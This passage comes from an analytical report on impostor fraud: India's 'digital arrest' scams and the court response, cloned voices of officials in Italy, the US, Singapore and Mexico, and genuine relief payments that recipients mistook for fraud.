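Neither agency knows how many people fraudsters contact, so neither can calculate how often an impostor succeeds. The closest available substitute is the number of complaints about unwanted calls to the National Do Not Call Registry, the FTC's list of people who refuse sales calls. According to the FTC, that number was still about 48% lower in the 2025 financial year than in 2021, when it was roughly five million. If fraudulent calls fell by a similar amount while losses rose, the average call must have taken more money from victims. But fraudsters may have moved to texts and messaging apps, and people who receive several such calls a day may have stopped complaining.

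Unreported losses are probably far larger than reported ones. The FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds, including unreported fraud, may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, nearly 16 times the $12.5 billion that people reported. That figure is the top of the agency's range, which depends on how many victims it assumes don't report their losses. If even a few per cent more of those victims reported each year, complaints would rise quickly without any change in the amount of fraud.

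Some victims do not report fraud because they do not know they were cheated. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% were unaware of the fraud. Someone who pays an impostor posing as a sergeant and believes the matter is closed also has no reason to complain, so the most convincing impostors may be the least likely to appear in complaint figures.

The agencies also do not count people who hang up on a real officer. Some of these people may report the genuine call as attempted fraud, and because the FTC does not verify reports, it could include the call in its total for government impersonation.

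## Fake police and courts on video calls: India's "digital arrest" fraud

Criminals in India use fake uniforms and mock offices, like some of the impostors who posed as foreign police to people in the United States, in a fraud known as "digital arrest". They pose as police officers, investigators or judges and tell victims that they are suspects. They then keep the victims in contact by phone and video, sometimes for months, and direct them to move money while the supposed investigation continues. The victims' compliance was observed, since they paid, but the accounts of these cases come from complaints and police files, which leave out people who hung up.

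### A professor's three months

*Digital Arrest Scams* (Mehta, 2026) describes three cases that India's federal investigating agency, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), is pursuing. In one, a professor at BITS Pilani, an Indian university, lost ₹7.67 crore (76.7 million rupees, or about $900,000).

The first call came in October 2023 from someone claiming to represent the telecom regulator. The caller said the professor's mobile number was linked to a cybercrime complaint but, as far as the report shows, did not yet ask for anything. The claim was frightening but plausible, because nobody can be sure that a stranger has not misused their number. Calling the regulator at this point, on a number from its website, would probably have ended the fraud.

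People posing as Mumbai police, CBI officers and officials of the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, then contacted her through Skype. They claimed she was connected to the money-laundering case involving Naresh Goyal, the founder of Jet Airways. That case was real, so anyone who looked it up would have found news reports that seemed to confirm the story, although the reports could not connect her to it. The three agencies did not independently confirm the story, though they appeared to, because every official had reached her through the same group of callers. A lawyer or an officer at the local police station could have given her an independent opinion.

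*Digital arrest* (Ashish, 2026), an essay by an Indian police officer, lists what the callers put on camera: fake identity cards, police uniforms, official logos, simulated offices and extra callers who play senior officers. Some claim to be judges. In another of the CBI's cases, a doctor in Gandhinagar, Gujarat, dealt with people posing as a telecom official, a police officer, public prosecutors and a notary, and received forged Enforcement Directorate documents. Few people have seen a real official document, so one that looks official persuades them. The victim could ask the office named at the top whether it issued the document, but only by finding its number independently.

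The callers told the professor that police had a warrant and would arrest her unless she cooperated. Her fear now helped the callers, because cooperating looked like the way to stay out of jail. The restaurant caller had used the same threat in Utah.

For more than three months the professor had to report her daily movements. The doctor had to stay in constant video contact and share her live location, even while travelling. According to Ashish, the callers tell victims to speak to nobody because a frightened person who cannot consult family, friends or a lawyer is easier to manipulate. Neither woman was locked up. The doctor's travel and the professor's withdrawals could have brought them into contact with people who would have recognised the fraud, but secrecy isolated them. A single conversation might have ended the fraud, as the assistant manager's call to her boss did in Mount Washington.

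The callers said that the professor's money needed "digital verification". She withdrew it in 42 transactions, deposited it in the accounts they named, and took out bank loans of ₹80 lakh (₹8 million) to pay more. The word "verification" implied that she would get the money back and that paying would help to clear her. The doctor's callers similarly spoke of "parking" assets. Each payment made it harder to stop, an example of the sunk-cost trap, because continued cooperation seemed to be the only way to recover the earlier sums and stopping meant admitting that they were gone.

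Bank staff could have asked questions during those 42 transactions and when the professor applied for loans. The doctor broke fixed deposits, borrowed, and sold gold and shares, sending ₹19.24 crore in total to about 30 accounts. Anyone who saw all of this would have found it strange, but each bank or buyer may have seen only part of it.

### How much of this is AI

The accounts of the CBI's cases describe video calls, forged papers and people playing roles, but do not mention cloned voices or deepfakes. Ashish writes that the criminal's greatest weapon is fear, not technology.

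The scammers have little need to copy a real person's face, because the victim has never met the supposed officer and a stranger in a convincing uniform is enough. A deepfake would matter more if the impostor claimed to be someone the victim would recognise, such as a well-known judge. The scammers can also forge documents without AI, although image software makes this easier.

The callers also don't need to save on labour once a victim has started to pay. The doctor's ordeal lasted 102 days, from 15 March to 25 June. The loss averages about ₹79,000 (roughly $900) for every hour of that period, day and night, which is many times the cost of keeping someone on the call. Automation would be more valuable at the start, when callers must get through many people who hang up to find one who stays.

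Software could also help callers who do not look or sound like Indian officers. Lokmat Times reports that 45% of India's cyber fraud complaints in 2025, of all kinds, involved fraud originating in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. Police suspected a syndicate based in Cambodia was behind the doctor's case. United Nations officials say criminals in Southeast Asia may already be using face-swapping tools, but that does not show that these callers did.

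The arrests so far do not show whether AI played a part either. The four suspects Mehta names all allegedly held or controlled accounts that received the money. Until investigators find the callers and examine their equipment, the reasonable conclusion is that uniforms, sets and scripts are enough to run this fraud, and that AI's contribution is unknown.

The cases also cannot show whether people obey more on video than by voice alone, as Milgram's telephone experiment might suggest, because every victim had video contact and was also subjected to fear, forged papers and isolation. The professor's case suggests that continuous surveillance is not essential, since a daily report of her movements was enough to keep her paying.

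### Complaints and losses

Most official figures come from the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, a government website where anyone can report an online crime. The table's figures for the first three years come from a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament. The complaint count for 2025 comes from a Supreme Court order reported in Prokerala's *SC issues fresh directions to strengthen fight against digital arrest scams* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026).

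| Period | Complaints | Complaints per month | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 3,300 | ₹91 crore | ₹23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 5,100 | ₹339 crore | ₹56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 10,300 | ₹1,936 crore | ₹157,000 |
| 2025 | 58,249 | 4,900 | ₹1,600–1,800 crore (estimate) | ₹270,000–310,000 (estimate) |
| January to August 2026 | over 21,900 | 2,700 | over ₹647 crore | ₹295,000 |

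Digital arrest fraud caused estimated losses of ₹1,600 crore to ₹1,800 crore in 2025. Lokmat Times reports that it accounted for 8% of the ₹19,812 crore lost to cyber fraud that year, or about ₹1,600 crore. *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (Sharma, 2026) gives a higher total for all cyber fraud, and 8% of that is about ₹1,800 crore.

Press reports on digital arrest often quote the much larger totals for all cyber fraud. Indians lost ₹22,845.73 crore to cyber fraud of all kinds in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026), and digital arrest made up about 8.5% of that sum. Investment fraud took 77% of the money lost in 2025. The digital arrest figures in the government's answer cover "digital arrest scams and related cyber crimes", so they may include some other frauds.

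Monthly complaints have fallen by almost three-quarters since 2024, from 10,300 to 2,700. Monthly losses have only halved, from about ₹161 crore to ₹81 crore, because the average loss per complaint nearly doubled. Callers may be choosing richer targets or holding them for longer. People who recognise the fraud and lose nothing may also have stopped reporting it, which would raise the average even if the calls had not changed.

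Much of the fall came before the Supreme Court took up the matter in October 2025. The portal received 17,718 complaints in January and February 2025, or almost 8,900 a month, which leaves 40,531 for the other ten months. Even if nobody had complained from October to December, the average from March to September would have been about 5,800 a month. Publicity, blocked phone numbers, police raids or a change in how people reported may have caused this earlier fall. Complaints kept falling after the court's first orders, then levelled off at about 2,700 a month from January to August 2026.

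Japan has a similar fraud, in which callers posing as police officers move the conversation to a messaging app, show a badge or an arrest warrant on screen, and ask for money so that investigators can examine it. Japan's National Police Agency recorded about 4,700 cases of police impersonation fraud in the first half of 2025, with losses of about ¥39 billion. That was roughly two-thirds of the money lost to what the agency calls special fraud, which criminals mostly carry out without meeting their victims. The average loss was about ¥8 million ($55,000) a case, against less than $2,000 per complaint in India in 2024. Japan is richer, and its figures cover offences recorded by police while the Indian portal's cover every complaint filed, so the gap does not mean that the method works better in Japan. Many of the Japanese victims were in their twenties and thirties, so the fraud does not depend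 on victims being deferential or lonely because of old age.

### The Supreme Court's case

In 2025 an elderly couple wrote to India's Supreme Court saying that impostors had used forged judicial orders to take their savings. They had lost ₹1.05 crore, according to Roy (2026), in *Supreme Court to vet RBI’s digital fraud regulations before notification*, or ₹1.5 crore, according to Mohanty (2026), in *SC issues 13-point directions to fight digital arrest scams*. Their letter led the court to open a case on its own initiative in October 2025. In December it put the CBI in charge of investigating the fraud and told phone companies and online platforms to cooperate. In February 2026 it ordered a uniform procedure for returning stolen money.

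On 4 August 2026 the court issued 13 further directions. It gave the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, four weeks to write a standard procedure for mule accounts, the bank accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. It gave states without cybercrime coordination centres four weeks to set them up, and told them to work towards adopting an electronic system for registering a victim's first police report. It also asked for figures, by state and by bank, on how much money victims had recovered. IANS' *NHRC Chief Urges Stronger Laws to Combat Digital Arrest Scams* (2026) reports that Justice V. Ramasubramanian, who chairs the National Human Rights Commission, said in June that the procedures for recovering money are often lengthy, costly and distressing.

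The court also directed officials to study possible changes, including a scheme for sharing losses between victims and institutions. The CBI takes cases with losses of at least ₹10 crore, far more than the couple whose letter started the proceedings lost. The court asked whether to lower that threshold and combine smaller cases that belong to one network.

The court also asked for a report on time limits for audio and video calls. A call that cut off after an hour, for example, would interrupt the victim's isolation by giving them a moment away from the callers. But the callers could ring back, and a general limit would also cut off doctors, teachers and families who have good reasons to talk for longer.

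In September, Mehta reported that the CBI had searched 89 locations in 20 states and arrested three people. One had allegedly received ₹1.95 crore in an account he had opened and moved it the same day. Another allegedly passed ₹1.5 crore through a company's account, and the third withdrew some of the money in cash. Arresting account holders makes it harder for the organisers to collect money, but the organisers can recruit others. Some account holders also say that criminals deceived them. Roy (2026), in *Digital arrest scamsters must be dealt with ruthlessly*, describes a hearing on 28 October in which accused people said that fraudsters had used their company's account without their knowledge. The court refused their request to combine the investigations against them because that would have forced victims across the country to travel to Delhi.

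#### A separate crime

At a hearing on 28 July, Chief Justice Surya Kant suggested that Parliament might make digital arrest a separate offence, with severe penalties and a power to freeze the accused's assets. The Pioneer's *SC asks Union Gov to consider defining digital arrest in criminal law* (2026) reports that the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, replied that existing law already covered it. Justice Joymalya Bagchi raised deepfakes as another new means of cheating and impersonation, and added that the court could not create a crime. The Solicitor General said that a draft bill would possibly deal with digital arrests, deepfakes and other online crimes. The mention of deepfakes at the hearing is not evidence that digital arrest callers use them.

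Hindustan Times' *Define digital arrest as a standalone offence* (2026) reports that the government hoped to present the bill during the parliamentary session then under way. Parliament next meets on 21 December for ten days, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*. A separate offence could bring longer sentences and quicker freezing of assets, but it would do little to deter callers in other countries unless police there arrested them.

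#### Who should bear the loss

On 29 October the court said that new central bank rules must make financial institutions compensate victims for at least the amount lost when the fraud resulted from the institution's failure of due diligence. Banks would also have to suspend transfers that do not fit an account's history, report them automatically and, where necessary, send someone to check that they were genuine. Hindustan Times' *Banks must compensate digital arrest victims if due diligence fails* (2026) adds that the court wanted banks to alert nearby police stations about unusual transactions.

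The case for this is that a victim who believes in the investigation sees a series of reasonable steps, while the bank sees a pensioner empty an account in weeks after saving for decades. A visit from bank staff would also let the victim check the caller's claims through a separate channel, without having to think of doing so. This is valuable because the fraud works by stopping victims from consulting anyone.

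Banks can answer that they only carried out their customers' instructions, since the victims made the transfers themselves. Customers may repeat a cover story when a clerk asks what the money is for. Suspending unusual transfers will also delay genuine ones, such as payments for a house or a hospital bill. Banks therefore face the same trade-off as a person deciding whether to trust a caller. Bagchi asked how many suspicious transactions banks had blocked and how many had gone unreported before a fraud came to light, figures that would help to judge this trade-off.

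The judges seemed to differ on how far banks' liability should go. The order would make a bank pay only if it had failed in its duties, but Bagchi asked why banks should not face strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove fault. The Attorney General, appearing for the central bank, said that bank employees had prevented some frauds and that complaints had fallen by about half. The central bank proposed to issue its rules by 30 November and put them into effect by 31 December, but the court said it would examine them first.

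The New Indian Express' *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims for loss if due-diligence failure established* (2026) reports that the judges noted losses of ₹800 crore so far in 2026 despite a 50% decline in "cybercrime". The ₹800 crore must refer to digital arrest, since Indians lose more than that to cyber fraud as a whole in a typical month. It also fits the ₹647 crore recorded by the end of August, which would reach about ₹800 crore by late October at the same monthly rate.

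### Whether knowing the law protects people

At the same hearing, the Chief Justice asked what kind of people believe they can be arrested by mobile phone (Jain, 2026, *What Kind Of People Believe They Can Get Arrested On Mobile?*). In the fuller version given by Pudhari News' *Digital Arrest Scam* (2026, in Marathi), the question was how someone living in a democracy could believe that a phone call alone had put them under arrest. The Chief Justice was also frustrated that people still fall for the fraud after so many public warnings.

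Courts see only the people who believed the callers. If criminals called a million people and 999 in every 1,000 recognised the fraud, there would still be 1,000 victims, and they need not be unusual in any lasting way. They might have been ill, tired or already worried about a tax matter when the phone rang. Two of the victims in the CBI's cases were a professor and a doctor, and education made no clear difference in the Chicago experiment. People who have not been in the situation also tend to underestimate how readily they would obey, as the nurses whom Hofling's team questioned but did not test seem to have done.

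Victims also don't have to start by accepting the idea of an arrest by phone, as the question assumes they do. The professor's callers started with a complaint about a phone number, then threatened an ordinary arrest on a warrant, which Indian police do make. A person who knows that nobody can be arrested over Skype could still believe that officers were on their way, and could see the video calls as a lenient alternative to a cell. Telling people that digital arrest does not exist therefore helps only against callers who use that phrase or claim to have made such an arrest.

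Other parts of the law would have been more useful to the professor. Ashish explains that, under India's code of criminal procedure, police must tell an arrested person the grounds for the arrest and inform a relative or another person they name. The arrested person has a right to meet a lawyer during questioning, and police cannot ordinarily hold anyone for more than 24 hours without a court's authority. An order to tell nobody and an "arrest" that lasts three months therefore both contradict the law. Anyone who remembered these rules during the call would have had good reason to doubt it.

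The difficult part is remembering them during the call, as the Lahore experiment and the forgotten rule in the McDonald's manual suggest. A victim who raises a legal objection is also speaking to someone who appears to be a senior officer, a prosecutor or a judge, and a victim who accepts that person's authority may conclude that they misunderstood the law.

The warnings may have contributed to the fall in complaints since 2024, but the other explanations could also account for it. The rise in the average loss suggests that warnings have limits. If they mainly help people hang up in the first few minutes, they will prevent many small losses but do little for someone already weeks into a supposed investigation. By then, the victim is responding to what looks like a case with their own name on the file rather than weighing a general warning about fraud, and a bank clerk or a relative is better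 placed to notice that something is wrong.

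## Cloned voices of named officials: an Italian minister, an American secretary of state and a sheriff

India's digital arrest callers posed as officers their victims had never met. Other fraudsters impersonate a named official, sometimes to people who have met that official or often heard them speak. A voice clone could matter more in these cases because the target can compare it with the voice they remember.

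Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Joe Biden's. The call used one of Biden's catchphrases and, prosecutors alleged, discouraged Democrats from voting in the primary, as Ramer recounts in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging it. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the call, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024), and the Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. A jury acquitted him on all criminal charges in June 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

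Candidates often send voters recorded messages, so nobody expected to be able to ask questions during this one. To comply, people only had to stay at home, which took no money or effort. Unlike a bank transfer, a call of this kind leaves no record of who complied.

### Italy: a minister and a ransom

In early February 2025, a businessman phoned his friend Guido Crosetto, the Italian defence minister, to ask why Crosetto's secretary had called to ask for a mobile number. Crosetto's staff had made no such call. An entrepreneur Crosetto did not know then contacted him, having already wired a large sum after speaking to someone he believed was the minister. Crosetto told him it was a scam and alerted the authorities. After several more such contacts, Crosetto published the story on X. D'Alessandro (2025) reports Crosetto's own account of these events in *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's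 voice with AI in ransom scheme*.

The callers posed as the minister's staff, as the minister himself and as a "General Giovanni Montalbano", who supplied the bank account. They asked for about €1 million to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. No such hostages existed, but weeks earlier the government had secured the release of Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist held in Iran, so the targets knew that such cases occurred. The supposed need to keep a ransom secret also gave the callers an excuse to ask for discretion.

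According to a report by the news agency ANSA, carried by Espansione TV (2025), the group approached Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, Diego Della Valle of Tod's, Marco Tronchetti Provera of Pirelli, Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, and the Aleotti, Beretta, Caltagirone, Caprotti and Del Vecchio families. As far as investigators had established by 20 February, only Moratti paid. If so, he was the entrepreneur whom Crosetto did not know.

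Moratti made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, while Espansione TV put the total at €980,000. According to Espansione TV, the group asked for almost another million, but Moratti reported them. Early reports placed the account in Hong Kong, but police found the money in the Netherlands and froze all of it. By 20 February banks were returning it. Moratti credited his immediate complaint and Crosetto's quick warning. The two Dutch account holders were placed under investigation, but investigators thought they might be acting for others who had planned the fraud, ANSA (2025) reported.

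Police questioned everyone who had spoken to the false minister, general or staff, so one payer among ten targets is closer to a success rate than complaint figures usually are. But the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the voice, because some targets never heard it. According to VelvetNews (2025), an assistant at Menarini, the Aleotti family's drug company, foiled the fraud after taking a call from a "Dr Giovanni Montalbano", who claimed to be calling for the minister. Global Village Space quotes Lucia Aleotti as saying it was "certainly not the most difficult scam" for the assistant to recognise, because the company had already received offers of paintings attributed to Caravaggio and Leonardo.

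Moratti heard a voice like Crosetto's, which presumably helped to persuade him. He could have known the minister's voice from television without knowing him personally. When D'Alessandro wrote, it was unclear whether the callers had played a recording or altered a live speaker's voice. The published accounts rest on what people heard on the telephone, so a skilled human mimic is also hard to rule out.

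In the published accounts, no target notices a flaw in the voice. The fraud came to light because a friend of the minister found the secretary's request odd, before hearing the clone, and could reach the minister directly. The nine refusals mattered little to the fraudsters. If the banks had not stopped the €980,000 payment from one target, they would have made an average of €98,000 for each of the ten people they targeted.

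### Rubio and the FBI's two alerts

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials since April. The sender was trying to get into the personal accounts of the recipients, mostly current or former officials and their contacts, according to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of fake texts, deepfake calls impersonating senior U.S. officials*. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that someone seemed to have obtained the contacts in the personal phone of Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Politicians and executives received messages and calls, some in a voice like hers, but not from her number.

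On 3 July the State Department cabled its embassies about someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress by text, voicemail and the encrypted messaging app Signal. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*, an Associated Press report, quotes an unnamed official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The Signal account's display name looked like an email address but was not a working one, according to Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice*.

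Neither report explains how the department found out. The cloned voicemail sounded like Rubio, and he was known to use Signal, so the channel was plausible too. But a voicemail can only open a conversation, and a foreign minister's staff have established ways to ask the State Department whether Rubio really wants to talk. Officials have reasons to play down such an incident, though, and the cable warned that information shared with a third party could leak if the impostor compromised any of the people contacted.

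In December, the FBI described the wider campaign in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) and now dated the activity back to 2023. The impostors posed as members of Congress, state officials, and White House and cabinet officials. Their targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances.

Most contacts begin with an ordinary text message, such as a proposal to arrange a call. After a brief exchange on a subject the target knows well, the impostor asks to move to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The FBI does not explain why, but one advantage is that the impostor can choose the name and picture the target sees there. The move can also seem to confirm the official's identity, since the official now appears in two places, but the impostor controls both accounts.

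On the app, the impostor builds rapport and may discuss trade or security policy, a possible meeting with the president, or the target's supposed nomination to a company's board. These approaches rely on flattery rather than the fear used by the Indian callers, and the target has a reason to keep the conversation quiet without being ordered to.

The impostor may then ask for a transfer to a foreign bank, a copy of a passport, an introduction to someone the target knows, or an authentication code. The code lets the impostor synchronise a device with the target's contact list. A target who sends it has lost no money and may not notice anything has happened.

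Impostors can find their next targets in the stolen contact list. They can also see who knows whom and which numbers to use, which makes an approach more plausible before the target hears any voice. An impostor who obtains an introduction also has a friend's endorsement. The messages to Wiles's contacts look like this stage of the method, although the public reports do not establish that the same people were responsible.

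The FBI does not report how many people the impostors approached, how many complied, or how many of those who complied had first heard a synthetic voice. Most first contacts are texts, so the impostors rely at first on the official's name and the topic, and a voice message can then reassure a target who has begun to doubt them. The bureau advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice to detect a clone, but this is of little use because, as it concedes in the same sentence, a clone and a genuine call can sound nearly identical. Its advice to check a new number through a contact method the target already trusts is sounder, because it does not depend on recognizing a fake by ear.

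### Singapore: a prime minister on Zoom

A 2026 case combined a named official's identity with a staged meeting. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message with the profile photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to meet Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email from a Proton Mail address, not a government one, requested urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. It came with a letter of guarantee with the prime minister's signature, promising that the government would repay the money within 15 business days. The victim also signed a non-disclosure agreement.

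The victim then joined a Zoom call that appeared to include the prime minister, the president, a cabinet minister, the foreign minister of Canada, and representatives of Singapore's central bank and the investment company BlackRock. The supposed officials gave a briefing, and the false prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance at the end. Someone posing as a lawyer contacted him afterwards, and he transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

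Police obtained footage of the call and listed its flaws in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). Lips did not match speech, every voice came through a single account, and the backgrounds looked distorted. The police concluded that the fraudsters had laid false speech over pre-recorded video, so they did not need software that could replace a face live. Guests at a briefing expect to listen, and one sentence that mentioned the guest made the recording seem live.

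The flaws are easy to list when replaying footage already known to be false. The victim had other things to attend to, and video calls between genuine officials also stutter and lose synchronisation. He later suspected something was wrong and on 14 May contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who exposed the fraud. The police had warned of such impostors on 6 May and had charged three people over SIM cards linked to earlier cases. The police do not give the dates of the transfers, so it is unclear whether the warning came too late or went unnoticed.

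The deepfakes probably contributed more here than in Italy. A victim can easily doubt a forged letter and a WhatsApp photograph, but would be embarrassed to doubt a dozen dignitaries who treat the matter as settled. However, this victim had accepted the invitation and signed the agreement before he saw anyone, so the name and the story had already largely persuaded him. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes criminals across the region copying national leaders in the same way.

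### Mexico: a fraud that may be older than its AI

In October 2026 Mexican authorities announced the arrest of a former state treasurer of Michoacán, his wife, two of their children and a bodyguard, whom they accuse of extortion through impersonation. An early AFP report, Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), lists judges, governors and presidential staff as the people extorted, but fuller Mexican accounts describe them as the people impersonated.

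The alleged method had two stages, according to Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026). Callers first posed as the private secretaries of senior officials to win victims' trust and collect their personal and professional details. The "official" then contacted them and asked for money, supposedly for political operations, faster payments, jobs or contracts. The former treasurer had phone numbers and knew who mattered from earlier work. Prosecutors say the group also used AI to create conversations in which officials appeared to discuss their business, and forwarded these to victims.

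Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) reports that the group had been taking money since at least 2021. The authorities do not say when it began to use AI. If it adopted AI later, the inside knowledge was enough to run the fraud and the cloned voices improved it. A judge opened proceedings against all five on 6 October and held them in custody. The accusations remain untested.

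In Italy, Singapore and Mexico, someone posing as a secretary or aide made the first contact. This looks normal because real ministers seldom place their own calls, and the fraudsters don't need to clone the voice of an assistant the target has never met. The introduction also leads the target to expect the famous voice. Similarly, the Arizona staff believed a payroll call far more readily than a tax call they had no reason to expect.

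### County officers

Sheriffs' offices, which police many American counties, have reported voice clones of much less famous people. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 19 October 2026) reports that fraudsters cloned the voice of Steve Moser of Osceola County, Florida, left a resident a voicemail and used Moser's picture. Despite the article's title, Moser was not the sheriff. Sheriff Chris Blackmon described the incident, and News6, the station Cole cites, calls Moser a captain. *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) refers only to a real deputy.

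In Rutherford County, Tennessee, a woman paid $7,500 in bitcoin after a caller who sounded like Captain Will Holton told her she had missed jury duty, according to NewsChannel 5's *Rutherford County Sheriff's Office warns of AI bitcoin scam*. Her phone showed the sheriff's office's real dispatch number. She then went to the office to speak to Holton, who knew nothing about the call. In North Carolina, a woman who received a voicemail from a supposed deputy ignored the number it gave and called the sheriff's office, as Wilson reports in *Scammers clone Wake County deputy's voice in sophisticated phone scam* (2025).

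Other callers used the same script without a cloned voice. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida warned of callers using the name of its real assistant chief deputy. In Flagler County, callers posed as two deputies who did not exist, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida law enforcement agencies warn of rise in scams, callers impersonating officers*.

| County | Identity the caller used | Alleged voice clone | What is known of the outcome |
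|---|---|---|---|
| Osceola, Florida | A real captain, with his picture | Yes | A resident received a voicemail |
| Rutherford, Tennessee | A real captain, with the office's number | Yes | The victim paid $7,500, then visited the captain |
| Wake, North Carolina | A deputy | Yes | The recipient rang the office and learned of the scam |
| Pinellas, Florida | A real assistant chief deputy | No | Recipients reported calls and a voicemail with an unrelated number |
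| Flagler, Florida | Two invented deputies, with the office's number | No | A recipient reported several calls |

There is little public evidence for the police allegations of cloning. None of these reports describes a technical analysis of a recording, and Cole notes that similar warnings in Georgia and Pennsylvania mention only callers who sometimes sound like local officers. Since listeners often mistake human voices for AI, some of the supposed clones may have been people with the right accent.

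A clone may survive a hasty check even if the resident has never heard the captain speak, because someone who looks up the officer online could find a photograph and perhaps a video, both matching the caller. Losses do not depend on a clone, however. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* describes another Osceola woman who lost $34,000 to a caller posing as law enforcement. Officials' advice afterwards concerned demands for payment by phone, which any caller can make.

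### A generic officer or a named one

A fake police officer can try the same story on anybody with a telephone, but a fake defence minister needs a target who would find a call from the minister plausible, which limits the fraud to a small circle of rich or well-connected people. Within that circle, a familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was calling, but Barrington and colleagues' listening test suggested that it is worth little against a clone. Cloning therefore does the most harm to people who could previously rely on recognising the speaker.

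Losses in complaints to the FBI about scams involving missed jury duty or court dates average $5,300, compared with €980,000 in Italy and S$4.9 million in Singapore. Fraudsters seeking such large sums can justify spending days researching one person, so automated calling would save them little. The American campaign also sought information, such as contact lists and views on trade negotiations.

Past contact with officials can make people easier or harder to deceive. Singapore's police noticed that the impostors seemed to choose business people who had dealt with government officials before. Such people find an invitation from the cabinet's secretary flattering but believable. Those past dealings may also have helped the victim reach the real secretary, though only after he had paid. Crosetto's friend used his connection to the minister at the first odd request and lost nothing, whereas the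 man who paid in the Italian case did not know him.

These cases suggest that slight acquaintance is the most dangerous kind, because it makes the contact plausible and the voice recognisable without giving the target an easy way to check with the real person. Closer acquaintance protects only people who use it to check. The relatives and friends in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* knew each other's voices well and still found the cloned calls persuasive. A fraud on Fideuram, an Italian private bank, suggests the same. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the bank's chairman believed he was dealing with a lawyer. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that the fraudsters had cloned a lawyer's voice and set up a false WhatsApp identity, and that the bank sent $108 million, of which about €36 million remained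 unrecovered.

When a fraudster copies a real person instead of inventing one, that person may find out, and has the motive and standing to warn others. Crosetto did so within days, but Lieutenant Donahue of Flagler County was invented, so there was no real officer to give a warning. In Italy, Singapore, Tennessee and North Carolina, the fraud collapsed when a target reached the real official or the official's office.

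That pattern partly reflects which cases become public. Someone who has paid a ransom eventually wants to know what happened to the hostages or the money, while someone who has sent an authentication code or given an opinion on trade policy to an impostor posing as a cabinet secretary may never have a reason to mention it to the real secretary.

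## Genuine official contact that people disbelieve

Crosetto's friend and the woman in North Carolina were right to doubt the people who contacted them, but the same doubt does harm when the official is real. This harm leaves few traces, because someone who throws away a genuine letter or ignores a genuine call may never learn of the mistake and has no fraud to report.

Research on distrust of officials covers three things: trust in an institution such as the police, belief that a particular call or letter comes from that institution, and willingness to do what it asks. Someone who trusts the police may still hang up on a real detective because the number looks odd, and people may pay a genuine tax bill on time even if they distrust the tax authority. Voice clones bear most directly on whether people believe a particular contact is genuine.

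### Relief payments in plain envelopes

In March 2020 the US Congress approved relief payments of up to $1,200 for an individual and $2,400 for a couple. The government sent nearly 4 million of these payments as prepaid debit cards in May and June to deliver the money faster, according to Heavy (2020). The IRS explained that each card came in a plain envelope from "Money Network Cardholder Services" and carried the names of Visa and the issuing bank, MetaBank. The FTC (2020) told consumers that they had to give a Social Security number to activate the card.

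An unknown company, an unexpected bank card and a request for a Social Security number probably appear together more often in fraudulent mail than in genuine government mail. If so, they should have made a careful reader less confident that the envelope was genuine. The Chicago researchers' false letter, by contrast, named a government body.

Many recipients also did not expect a card. In Axne's *Letter to Hon. Steve Mnuchin, Secretary of Treasury and Hon. Charles Rettig*, members of Congress complained that the Treasury and the IRS had not told the public about the cards, and that some people had cut them up or thrown them away as a fraud. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one recipient, Vicki Wade, told a Texas television station she feared a scam because an automated system wanted her name, address and Social Security number. Zack Stanton, an editor at the news website Politico,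 nearly threw away a $2,400 card that had his name wrong. Lisa Boscala, a Pennsylvania state senator, told her Twitter followers "IT IS NOT A SCAM!", according to UPI (2020).

The Treasury's count for June comes from the television station News 12, and the later counts from Forbes, as Heavy relayed them.

| Date in 2020 | Cards not yet activated | Share of nearly 4 million |
|---|---|---|
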